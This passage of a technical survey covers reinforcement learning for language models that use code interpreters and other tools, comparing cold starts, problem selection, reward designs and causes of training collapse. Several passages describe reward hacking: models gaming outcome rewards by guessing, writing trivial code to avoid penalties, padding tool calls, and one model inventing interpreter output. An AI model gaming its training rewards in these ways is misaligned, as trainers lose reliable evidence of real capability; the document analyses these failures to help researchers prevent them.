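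The researchers had the resources to run reinforcement learning only on models with 1.5 billion parameters, which they first trained on about 10,000 solutions from the larger models. The version that learned from the hand-made hints scored 34.0% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and 41.0% after it. Another version, trained on demonstrations produced with a single general hint at the start of each solution, went from 30.6% to 43.1%. The version that scored higher before reinforcement learning scored slightly lower after it, so accuracy after the cold start does not reliably predict final accuracy.

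### Choosing a teacher and knowing when to stop

The May 2026 recipe also cautions against judging a teacher by its accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools, but they used the tools differently. GPT-OSS-120B used the interpreter on 99.7% of problems, in short snippets that built on earlier results. MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4%, usually in long, self-contained programs.

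The team trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 16,000 solutions each from GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. It made 29.3 calls per attempt and wrote 37,200 tokens after learning from GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens, with lower accuracy, after learning from MiniMax-M2.7. The team's explanation is that a small model can write short snippets reliably, while a long program gives it more chances to make a mistake and then use up its token budget on debugging. Short snippets depend on a sandbox that keeps its variables between calls, so the finding may not extend to systems like ReTool.

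For demonstrations, the team kept problems that the teacher solved much more often with the interpreter than without it. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the student scored 75.0% after training on this selection, compared with 69.6% after training on a random selection and 58.3% before training. The differences were much smaller on BeyondAIME, where the scores were 53.5%, 52.3% and 50.3%, respectively.

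The same training made the model much worse at reasoning without tools. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. In one case, the model wrote Python with no sandbox available, made up the output and reasoned from it. It then repeated nearly the same line more than 1,500 times until it hit the limit. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data raised text-only accuracy to 49.0% and barely reduced accuracy with tools. Dropping solutions longer than 16,000 tokens then raised the HMMT score from 78.3% to 82.5%.

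The length of the cold start matters too. Early on, the 30-billion-parameter model copied the form of tool calls without using them well, and its accuracy fell. It then recovered and improved, but later began to pick up incidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length. The team started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed, even though the model scored higher after 16 passes than after 8. The team therefore advises deciding when to end the cold start by response length and by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

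After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen3 models scored as follows:

| Model | Tool | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, original | no | 82.5% | 68.8% | 54.3% |
| 4 billion, trained | no | 79.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| 4 billion, trained | yes | 96.7% | 86.7% | 71.3% |
| 30 billion, original | no | 88.8% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30 billion, trained | no | 89.2% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
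| 30 billion, trained | yes | 99.2% | 92.5% | 82.5% |

Text-only reasoning recovered almost completely and improved on most tests. The reinforcement learning stage probably helped, because it presented every problem both with and without the tool. That stage also seems to account for most of the gain on BeyondAIME, where none of the cold starts reported for the smaller model scored above 53.5% with tools.

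### Putting worked examples in the prompt

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, avoid a cold start by placing three worked examples in the prompt during reinforcement learning. Each example shows the reasoning, a tool call, the result and the answer. The model follows this pattern, and training reinforces its successful attempts. They then cut the examples to two and finally to none, so that the finished model works without them. GPT-5.2 wrote the examples, so the method still needs a teacher model, but it needs only three solutions from it instead of thousands.

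Most of the evidence comes from web search. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 40.2% correct across five sets of questions. O²-Searcher, a system of the same size that begins with a cold start, averaged 37.3%, though it did better on two of the sets. The systems also differ in other ways, so the cold start may not explain the gap.

The method also appears fragile. Ye and colleagues added a stage with one example, which might be expected to make the withdrawal of examples more gradual, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 75.4% to 20.8%. They suggest that the extra stage encouraged the model to stop searching too early. With only one run of each schedule, it is hard to tell whether the schedule caused the drop or the run went wrong for another reason.

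For mathematics, they compare their method with ReTool under the heading Qwen3-8B. Their table lists ReTool at 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 49.3% on AIME 2025, and their method at 64.1% and 51.7%. They conclude that their method keeps up with ReTool without supervised training. However, the ReTool scores are exactly those published for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older and larger model, by Feng and colleagues, who report no experiment with Qwen3-8B.

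The comparison therefore does not hold, because it mixes the effect of the method with that of the starting model. Qwen3-8B is already strong. Luo and colleagues list it at 76.0% and 67.3% in thinking mode without a tool, well above what Ye and colleagues reached with a tool. The model would start from a lower score with thinking switched off, so their training may still have helped. A fair test would run both methods on the same model with the same settings.

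### Choosing problems the model can sometimes solve

Li and colleagues took ToRL's problems from three public collections, NuminaMath, MATH and DeepScaleR. They removed proofs and questions whose answers are hard to check, which left 75,149 problems. They then used LIMR, a method for selecting reinforcement learning data, to pick 28,740 with balanced difficulty. All their experiments use the smaller set, so it is unclear how much this last selection helped.

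Difficulty matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical results. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

With 16 attempts, getting both successes and failures is almost certain when $p$ is 50%. The probability falls to 56% when $p$ is 5% or 95%, and to 15% when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves therefore also waste much of the computation.

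Difficulty also depends on the model. Yu and colleagues trained two models on the same 30,000 problems. Qwen3-4B improved steadily, but the average reward of Qwen2.5-7B stayed around zero. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model, attempt every problem eight times and discarded those it solved always or never. From the rest, they chose a set that was as hard for it as the original set had been for Qwen3-4B. Training on the new set worked much better.

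Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model solves a problem. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of eight failures in a row, so the filter will discard many hard problems that could have been useful. The estimate also goes out of date as the model improves.

Filtering during training deals with the second difficulty. Mai and colleagues drop any group in which more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the attempts are correct. With 16 attempts per problem, that keeps groups with 4 to 12 successes. This filter removes lucky guesses on very hard problems, but also genuine first successes. Luo and colleagues drop only groups in which every attempt has the same result.

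The May 2026 recipe deliberately favours hard problems. The team gathered about 20,000 problems from competition books and puzzle sites, and removed those that were incomplete, duplicated or hard to check. They then had DeepSeek-Speciale, a strong reasoning model, try each problem eight times, and kept the 4,325 it solved fewer than six times. The team expects attempts that use the interpreter to have an advantage on problems too hard for text alone, without any special reward for tool calls. The selection sets no minimum number of successful attempts, so it can include problems that DeepSeek-Speciale never solved, but a filter during training removes groups of attempts that give no signal.

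Variety in the training problems may also help. Yu and colleagues' set of 30,000 problems covers mathematics, programming and science. Qwen3-4B passed 50% on AIME 2025 within 150 steps when trained on this set, but took 220 steps when trained on a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 64 problems, so neither run had gone through its whole set by then, and repetition of the smaller set does not explain the difference.

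### Matching the start to the model

A sensible first step is to give the model the tool and the prompt, sample a few hundred attempts and count the working programs. If there are many, as with Qwen2.5-Math, reinforcement learning can probably begin right away without a teacher, which also makes it easier to see what reinforcement learning itself contributes.

A cold start suits thinking models, which otherwise tend to ignore the interpreter. It is also safer when the model has to learn an unfamiliar call format or make dozens of calls per problem. The demonstrations should contain programs that have been run. If the model must still work without tools, the demonstrations should also include some text-only solutions.

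Worked examples in the prompt are worth trying when a model follows examples well but few demonstrations of the tool exist. They make every early attempt take longer to process, and the schedule for removing them needs testing on a small run first. For mathematics with a code interpreter, they have not yet been fairly compared with a cold start.

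## Choosing the reward

After choosing a starting model and a set of problems, the trainer has to decide what to reward. The simplest rule is to score only the final answer. Researchers have tried many additions to this rule, and several have made the trained model worse.

### Scoring only the final answer

Like the default version of ToRL, ReTool uses an outcome reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) contrasts such rewards with step-level rewards, which also score intermediate stages and so help to assign credit.

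Feng and colleagues chose the plain rule for ReTool to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the trainer intended, and to let the model find its own ways of using code. Under this rule, the model gets no reward for running a pointless program and no penalty for a failed one if it still answers correctly.

*PRIOR* (2026), a November paper on models that can zoom into images and run code, still uses the plain rule and gives no bonus for using tools. Any change in tool use during training must therefore come from rewarding correct answers, which makes the experiment easier to interpret.

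A model can still exploit an outcome reward by guessing. A blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries on AIME but once in four on a four-option multiple-choice question, so training problems need answers that are hard to guess. Programming tasks, where the reward comes from running tests, have other loopholes.

### Penalizing programs that fail

Li and colleagues noticed that programs ran without errors more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, so they tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward of any attempt that contained failing code. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better with the penalty. Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple programs, which rarely fail but do little to solve the problem.

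The earlier group of 16 attempts with 4 correct answers illustrates the effect on GRPO. Suppose two of the correct attempts contain an error that the model then repaired, and none of the wrong attempts contains failing code. The repaired attempts now score 0.5, so the mean reward is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.768.

| Attempts | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
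| 2 correct, no errors | +1.73 | +2.03 |
| 2 correct, error repaired | +1.73 | +1.38 |
| 12 wrong | −0.58 | −0.57 |

Training still reinforces the repairs, though less than the clean solutions, which seems harmless. The penalty causes more trouble when all 16 attempts are wrong. Without it, such a group has no effect on the model. If 4 of the 16 contain failing code, the penalty gives those 4 an advantage of −1.73 and the other 12 an advantage of +0.58. The model then learns only to avoid failing code, which is easiest to do by writing trivial code or none.

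A smaller penalty doesn't help here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, a penalty of 0.05 produces practically the same advantages as one of 0.5. A trainer who wants a penalty could drop such groups, even when the total rewards within them differ.

ToRL's experiment is weak evidence about repairs if it kept the default cap of one program per attempt. A trainer testing the penalty in a longer loop should check whether programs get shorter and whether fewer attempts use code. If accuracy stays flat, a rising share of programs that run doesn't show that the penalty is helping.

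### Rewarding the right form and the right call

A format reward gives the model credit for laying out its output correctly. It adds little in mathematics, because the scoring software already requires a boxed answer and the interpreter runs only code that is in the right place. It matters more when the model must choose among many tools and fill in their arguments.

Qian and colleagues studied this setting in ToolRL. Each of their 4,000 training examples includes reference calls, so software can compare the model's calls with them. A correct layout earns 1 point. The calls themselves earn between −3 and 3 points, according to

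$$R_{\text{correct}}=6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}}+r_{\text{param}}+r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}}-3,$$

where the three terms measure agreement on tool names, argument names and argument values, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total.

Suppose the reference call searches for flights with three arguments: origin, destination and date. The model calls the right tool with the right origin and destination but leaves out the date. The call scores 1 for the tool name, 2/3 for the argument names and 2 for the values, out of a possible 5. Its reward is 6 × 3.67/5 − 3 = 1.4, where an all-or-nothing rule would give −3. Partial credit lets GRPO distinguish a nearly correct call from a useless one.

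Qian and colleagues trained three small models with variants of this reward and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models choose and call software functions:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described above | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Exact match or nothing | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |
| Layout worth as much as correctness | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
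| Weight shifts gradually from layout to correctness | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Weight shifts abruptly after 30 steps | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Extra reward for longer reasoning | 33.2% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

The reward for longer reasoning made the models write more, but the smallest model lost 13 percentage points. Most of the loss came from cases where none of the available tools was suitable. With the length reward, the model correctly refrained from calling a tool in only 4.5% of these cases, down from 56.4%. The figure was also low with exact matching (12.2%) and with the heavier layout reward (16.4%), even though the model was about as good as before at writing simple calls. Testing only on tasks that need a tool would not have revealed this problem.

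Training reward can also be misleading. A 3-billion-parameter model that imitated 400 examples before reinforcement learning earned more reward during training than one that skipped this stage, but it scored 46.4% on the leaderboard, compared with 53.0% for the other model.

Partial credit can also favor the wrong tool. Under the published formula, a call to the wrong tool with all three flight arguments correct would earn 1.8, more than a call to the right tool with the date missing. *MATCH* (2026) calls this problem credit leakage and prevents it by checking arguments only when the tool name is correct.

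Mathematics is harder to score this way, because many programs can solve the same problem. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) rewards a program for textual similarity to a reference program, provided the layout is correct. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the reference is `print(sum(range(101)))`. A character-by-character comparison gives `print(sum(range(100)))` a similarity of 0.95, although it prints the wrong total because it stops at 99. The correct program `print(100*101//2)` gets only 0.51.

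Even so, this stage raised the accuracy of DeepTool's 7-billion-parameter model from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 38.3% to 40.4% on AIME 2024. Accuracy on AMC 2023, an easier competition, fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether the similarity reward worked better than a plain outcome reward would have.

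### Rewarding fewer calls

Tool calls take time and sometimes cost money. *OTC* (2025) gives a correct answer a higher reward if it needed fewer calls. This method cut tool calls by up to 73.1% at comparable accuracy. A later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, also objects to "cognitive offloading", in which a model relies on the tool instead of its own reasoning. That objection is stronger for questions the model can answer from memory than for long arithmetic, which is what the interpreter is for.

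A penalty for each tool call may teach the model to avoid the tool when it needs it. Suppose the model solves a type of problem 90% of the time in text and 99% of the time with one program. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each call subtracts 0.1, the average reward is 0.90 without the program and 0.89 with it. Training would therefore favour the less accurate method. Penalising calls only in correct attempts barely changes the result. A penalty per call would probably worsen the problem for thinking models, which tend to neglect the interpreter even under a plain outcome reward.

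Measuring success by efficiency can hide a loss of accuracy. The later version of OTC reports "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.4. If it solves only 60 but makes 60 calls, its productivity rises to 1. Results therefore have to include accuracy as well, preferably with separate figures for problems that are hard to solve in text.

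Several papers penalize only the tool calls beyond an allowance. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each call after the sixth. It also adds a bonus for using tools, but only if the answer is correct, no call fails, and earlier tests of the model with and without tools suggested that tools help on that question. *LightSearcher* (2025) applies a similar idea to search by penalizing extra calls only when the model could have answered from memory.

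*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) bases its limit on tool calls on the number of calls in a reference solution. It needs a limit because another part of its reward favors covering the reference calls, which a model can do by making more calls. On examples where no call is appropriate, the model scores 1 for making none and 0 otherwise. This directly trains it to avoid inappropriate calls, an ability that ToolRL's smallest model lost under some rewards.

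### Rewarding programs that run, one step at a time

*THOR* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same observation as ToRL: when a program runs successfully, the final answer is more likely to be correct. Hard problems probably cause both coding errors and wrong answers, so this correlation does not prove that making programs run will produce more correct answers. ToRL's penalty was based on the same correlation and did not help.

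THOR, however, keeps the reward for correct answers separate from the reward for working code. A whole attempt gets 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When a program fails, THOR returns to a point partway through the reasoning that led to it. The model writes the rest of that reasoning and a new program several times, and each version gets a reward based on whether its program runs. GRPO compares these versions only with one another, so the advantage applies to a short stretch of text around the failure, and an otherwise good solution does not lose credit for one broken program.

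Going back into the reasoning matters because a program depends heavily on the plan written before it. If the plan stayed fixed, the new programs might all fail in the same way, leaving GRPO no differences to compare.

The step reward still credits any program that runs, including one that prints a constant. A trainer could detect this by sampling the regenerated programs and checking whether their output contributes to the solution. The problem is limited in THOR, because it uses this reward only where a program has already failed.

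Chang and colleagues also exclude attempts with failed programs from the whole-attempt stage, because the sandbox, rather than the model, can cause a failure. In the group of 16, the two repaired solutions would drop out. The final-answer reward then never reinforces reading an error message and fixing the code. This suits THOR, which discards the failed step and tries again at test time, but would be a poor fit for a system that relies on the model to debug its own programs.

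The 1.5-billion-parameter THOR model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with code scored 7.1%. THOR's training added a cold start and both kinds of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the step reward.

### Training a judge of tool calls

A program can run and still be useless, so Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a small model to score each call. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the training examples, giving a call 1 if it was both necessary for progress and well made, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators checked 100 trajectories and found the labels 89% accurate on each criterion.

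The judge's score goes to the end of each tool call, and the final answer keeps its own reward. Ma and colleagues tested this on search questions and on mathematics with Python. In each case they compared it with the same training without the judge:

| Task and model size | Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | PPO | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 43.2% | 45.4% |
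| Mathematics, 7 billion | PPO | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | GRPO | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Search, 3 billion | PPO | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| Search, 3 billion | GRPO | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Search, 7 billion | PPO | 37.9% | 40.0% |
| Search, 7 billion | GRPO | 46.9% | 48.6% |

The gains are small, but all eight comparisons favour the judge. The gains also vary across benchmarks. For the smallest mathematics model trained with GRPO, about two thirds of the average gain comes from AIME 2025, and the MATH500 score did not change. The judge made each training step 8.8% slower in the search setup where Ma and colleagues timed it.

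The first version with GRPO taught the model to avoid calls. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes. If first calls average 0.9, second calls average 0.6, and GRPO compares them all with a common average of 0.75, an ordinary second call counts as a bad one, and the model learns to stop after the first. The solution was to compare each call only with others at the same position in the sequence. Average calls per search question then rose from 2.36 to 2.72, and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%.

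The opposite problem appears when the judge's score has too much weight. With PPO, each call adds its score, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. At a weight of 0.3, five good calls could add up to 1.5 before discounting, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Search accuracy at this weight was 30.6%, below the 32.8% for the outcome reward alone. The best weight was 0.05.

The judge's criteria also matter. When the judge scored only how well the model made each call, not whether it was needed, the search model made almost exactly four calls per question on every dataset, easy or hard, and accuracy fell to 31.1%. A call count that hardly varies with difficulty is a good sign that the model is making calls whether or not it needs them.

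Ma and colleagues tested seven kinds of extra signal in this search setup, including two methods from other papers and a judge that evaluated whole trajectories. Five of the seven did worse than the outcome reward alone. The labels also partly reflect taste. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 labeled a program low quality because it contained unused code, although its output was correct.

### Guiding trials of unfamiliar tools

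Most of these additions discourage calls that look wasteful. With an unfamiliar tool, however, a failed call may be the only way to learn how it works. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, by training models on some apps and testing them on tasks that required others.

One comparison includes MatchTIR, which rewards each tool call for matching a reference solution. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 69.1% of tasks with familiar tools, compared with 58.3% for plain GRPO. On tasks with unseen tools, it made about a third fewer calls than with GRPO but succeeded on 54.0% of tasks, compared with 56.8%. That difference is 12 of 417 tasks and could be due to chance. But at this model size, the other four methods in the comparison that score individual turns also did better than GRPO on familiar tools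 and worse on unseen ones.

ToolCompass leaves the reward alone. It adds a training objective that makes the model represent calls with the same function in a similar way, such as searching for products on Amazon and searching for songs on Spotify. It turns the model's internal state at the end of a call into a vector $\mathbf z$ of length 1. Each function $k$ has a typical direction $\boldsymbol\mu_k$, and the objective raises the probability of the correct function under

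$$p(k\mid\mathbf z)=\frac{\exp(\boldsymbol\mu_k\cdot\mathbf z/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\boldsymbol\mu_j\cdot\mathbf z/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the functions are separated. The trainer must label the function of every training tool but does not need reference solutions.

With this objective, success rose to 70.6% on familiar tools and 64.8% on unseen ones. On the unseen tools, ToolCompass made 26.5 calls per task, compared with 31.6 for GRPO and 20.9 for MatchTIR. It made 4.1 unproductive trials, compared with 12.8 for GRPO, and 12.6 useful trials, compared with 10.5 for GRPO and only 4.2 for MatchTIR. These differences are not visible in the total number of calls, which counts useful and unproductive trials together.

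The finding has limited relevance for a model that only ever uses a Python interpreter. It matters more if the model will later receive a search engine, which would be an unfamiliar tool. A reward that makes the model reluctant to experiment could then hurt it, even if its mathematics scores had improved.

### When an extra signal is worth the risk

For mathematics with an interpreter, the outcome reward is a sensible starting point as long as the model solves some of its problems. ToRL's penalty brought no gain, and the learned judge added about two percentage points but required labelled data and a second model to maintain. When the model rarely succeeds, easier problems or a better cold start may be a simpler remedy than changing the reward.

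Extra reward signals are easier to justify when a task needs a long series of correct calls to different tools and almost every early attempt fails. Partial credit can then reward the attempts that came closer. A penalty for tool calls also makes sense when the calls are expensive, provided the trainer has decided how much accuracy to give up for the savings.

The additional reward should be small enough that a wrong answer can't get a higher total reward than a right one. With GRPO, the trainer also has to check groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because even a tiny additional reward can dominate the comparison there. Comparing answers separately on each reward, as Chang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues do, avoids some of this problem.

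A fair test needs a second run that starts from the same model and uses only the outcome reward. *PRIOR* offers four useful measurements for comparing the runs: accuracy with tools available, accuracy with them removed, the share of attempts that execute a tool call, and accuracy on those attempts. If accuracy on the attempts that use tools rises while their share falls, the model may simply be limiting tool use to easy problems.

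## Keeping multi-turn training stable

Training with tools can fail even with a good starting model, suitable problems and a sound reward. Accuracy rises for a while, then the model starts to write broken programs or nonsense and never recovers. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports a typical case. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics with a multi-turn version of GRPO, became more accurate at first, but its accuracy then fell below that of a reference model without tools.

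### Why tools make collapse more likely

In text-only training, the model continues its own text, so most of the earlier tokens had a fairly high probability. A code tool may return output that the model would almost never have produced, such as a traceback or a long list of numbers. Loss masking keeps this output out of the training objective, but the model still has to write its next turn after it. Its predictions become less certain, so it samples unlikely tokens more often. The following turn then has to continue from those tokens as well, which makes its predictions even less certain.

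Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, traced this through an attempt with four turns. The model's tokens were probable in the first turn, stretches of improbable tokens appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. The team also trained a version limited to one turn, so that the model never wrote anything after a tool result. Training ran smoothly for this version but collapsed for the multi-turn one.

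Improbable tokens are harmful because they produce large updates. The gradient is the change in the model that a batch of attempts calls for, and its norm is the size of that change. For a sampled token $c$ that clipping does not exclude, Xue and colleagues show that the gradient at the model's output has a norm proportional to

$$\rho\,|\hat{A}|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2},$$

where $P(j)$ is the current probability of token $j$, and $\rho$ and $\hat{A}$ are the probability ratio and the advantage from PPO's objective. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The square root is 0.014 if the model sampled the likely token and 1.40 if it sampled the unlikely one, a hundred times as much.

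The ratio $\rho$ can make this worse. PPO's clipping does not limit it when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen, because the objective applies the full penalty to changes in the wrong direction. A token that started at a probability of 0.30 cannot reach a ratio above about 3.3, but one that started at 0.0001 reaches a ratio of 20 if other updates from the same batch raise its probability to 0.002.

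In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) used entropy, $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, to measure the model's uncertainty after tool results. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. It rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and rose more after search results than after Python output. Training on search may therefore be even harder to keep stable than training with an interpreter.

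*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) summarizes several other explanations for collapse from work on search agents. One is that successful and failed attempts contain much the same tool calls, so penalizing the failures also suppresses correct calls. Another is that the model's outputs converge on a fixed template regardless of the question. More than one of these could contribute to collapse in the same run.

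### Warning signs

Spikes in the gradient norm are an obvious warning of instability. In an extreme case from *Dr. MAS* (2026), where three cooperating agents trained on a search task with GRPO, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then stopped being a valid number.

The share of programs that execute successfully is another useful measure. In the run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tool calls succeeded less and less often while the model used the tool about as often as before, so counting tool calls would not have revealed the problem. A trainer can also count turns that contain neither a complete program nor a final answer.

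Entropy can fall too low or rise too high during training. When it is too low, attempts at the same problem become nearly identical and GRPO has little to compare. Some trainers therefore add a bonus for high entropy, but *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) warns that this often makes entropy rise continuously. Shang and colleagues left the bonus out of rStar2-Agent because uncontrolled growth in entropy can also end in collapse.

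Sometimes only the format of the model's tool calls breaks down. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model increasingly confused the special markers that open a tool call and end a turn. Eventually it mostly opened a call and then ended the turn without writing the call. Reinforcement learning ran smoothly when supervised training on tool use came first. Even with that training, Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed occasionally, but only after reaching a much higher score.

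### Discarding attempts with empty turns

Xue and colleagues call a turn with neither a complete program nor a final answer a void turn. It may contain half a program, repetitive text, or a response that breaks off because the model sampled the end-of-text token too early. SimpleTIR drops the whole attempt from the update if any turn is void. Void turns are rare in successful attempts, so the rule discards few good examples.

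They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model without a cold start, allowing five turns at first and ten later. They also tried four alternatives, which were unstable, so the table gives the best score that each method reached within 1,000 updates:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard attempts with void turns (SimpleTIR) | 50.5% | 88.4% |
| Plain multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
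| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios $\rho$ | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but still train on the attempt | 26.1% | 77.3% |

Text-only reinforcement learning reached 22.1% on AIME 2024, so the interpreter brought no benefit under plain multi-turn training.

Ignoring tokens with low probabilities or high ratios helped little, even though it targets the large gradients. Xue and colleagues suggest that the thresholds are hard to tune and that these methods leave a second problem unsolved. When an attempt ends in nonsense, its sound early turns get the same negative advantage as the nonsense, which teaches the model to avoid working over several turns. Stopping at a void turn has the same weakness, because the whole attempt still counts as a failure.

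Discarding failures can also backfire. Shang and colleagues tried leaving out attempts that exceeded the length limit, so that good reasoning would not be penalized for its length. The share of overlong attempts rose. Many were repetitive, and without a negative reward, training did not discourage them. Shang and colleagues went back to counting overlong attempts as wrong. The success of SimpleTIR's rule therefore does not justify discarding other kinds of failure.

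### Keeping the cleaner successes

Shang and colleagues were more concerned about the quality of successful attempts. Under plain GRPO, the error rate of tool calls in correct attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. An outcome reward reinforces the failed calls along with everything else in a correct attempt.

Their method, Resample on Correct, generates 32 attempts at each problem and trains on 16. It keeps a random half of the wrong attempts, so that the model still learns from a variety of mistakes. It also keeps half of the correct ones, but favours those with few errors. If 8 of the 32 attempts are correct, 4 correct and 12 wrong attempts remain, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 respectively, as in the earlier example.

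The software chooses among the correct attempts by giving each a penalty score, which is the share of its tool calls that failed plus an amount for faulty formatting, such as several answer blocks. An attempt's chance of selection is inversely proportional to its score. With no formatting faults, an attempt with one failure in four calls scores 0.25 and one with three failures scores 0.75, so the first is three times as likely to be picked. An attempt with no tool calls scores 0.5, so it is less likely to be picked than one that uses the tool cleanly.

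The penalty score affects only the selection and never enters the reward, so a group of entirely wrong attempts still produces no update.

Training started from Qwen3-14B-Base, after a supervised stage that taught instruction following and tool calls but no mathematical reasoning:

| Stage | Length limit (tokens) | Steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised training | | | 3.3% | 0% |
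| 42,000 problems | 8,000 | 300 | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| Same problems, longer answers | 12,000 | 85 | 77.0% | 64.8% |
| 17,300 harder problems | 12,000 | 125 | 80.6% | 69.8% |

After 510 steps, the finished model is about as accurate as Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which scores 79.3% and 70.4%. Its answers on AIME 2024 are much shorter, averaging 9,340 tokens compared with 14,748 for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on GPQA, the science test, rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, although the reinforcement learning used only mathematics. On the Berkeley test of function calling, the score fell from 63.1% to 60.8%.

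Shang and colleagues compared Resample on Correct with plain GRPO over 300 steps. Resample on Correct had higher accuracy and shorter answers throughout. However, it generated 32 attempts per problem, twice as many as plain GRPO, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts to choose from.

Even with this method, both the policy and the reward collapsed when training continued past step 510. Shang and colleagues tried sampling more randomly, allowing longer answers and more tool calls, loosening the clipping limit and resetting the optimizer, but none of these helped. They suspect the model had reached the limit of what its base model could do. Repeating the run with a larger base model would be one way to test this.

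### Dividing one score among several turns

SimpleTIR and Resample on Correct filter the attempts used for training, but every turn in a selected attempt still gets the same advantage. The digit problem from ReTool shows the effect this can have. It requires a four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 when any one of its digits is changed to a 1. Only 5624 and 5694 meet this condition, and the correct answer comes from the larger.

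Suppose the model computes the right remainders in its first turn. In the second, it writes a program that counts upwards and stops at the first number with the property, so the interpreter returns 5624. The problem asks for the greatest such number, but the model does not correct this in its third turn and gives the wrong answer 629.

Assume that 4 of the 16 attempts at this problem succeed, so the chance of success at the start is about 25%. Assume also that the chance is 75% after the correct first turn and back to 25% after the second, because the model might still notice the mistake. One form of turn-level credit gives each turn the change in the chance of success. The last column divides this change by 0.433, the standard deviation of rewards of 1 and 0 in this group, to put it on GRPO's scale:

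| Turn | Chance before | Chance after | Whole-trajectory advantage | Turn-level advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: correct remainders | 25% | 75% | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| 2: program stops too early | 75% | 25% | −0.58 | −1.15 |
| 3: wrong answer | 25% | 0% | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Whole-trajectory credit discourages the correct first turn as much as the faulty program, whereas turn-level credit reinforces the first turn and penalizes the second turn most. The three turn-level values add up to −0.58, so the final result is the same but is now divided among the turns.

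Whole-trajectory credit can also discourage tool use in general. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* found that wrong attempts contained more tool calls on average than correct ones. If 4 correct attempts make one call each, 12 wrong attempts make three each, and every call counts equally, the total credit for calls is 4 × 1.73 − 36 × 0.58, or about −14. Averaging over more attempts does not remove this bias. Giving each attempt the same total weight reduces it, because each call in a longer attempt then counts for less.

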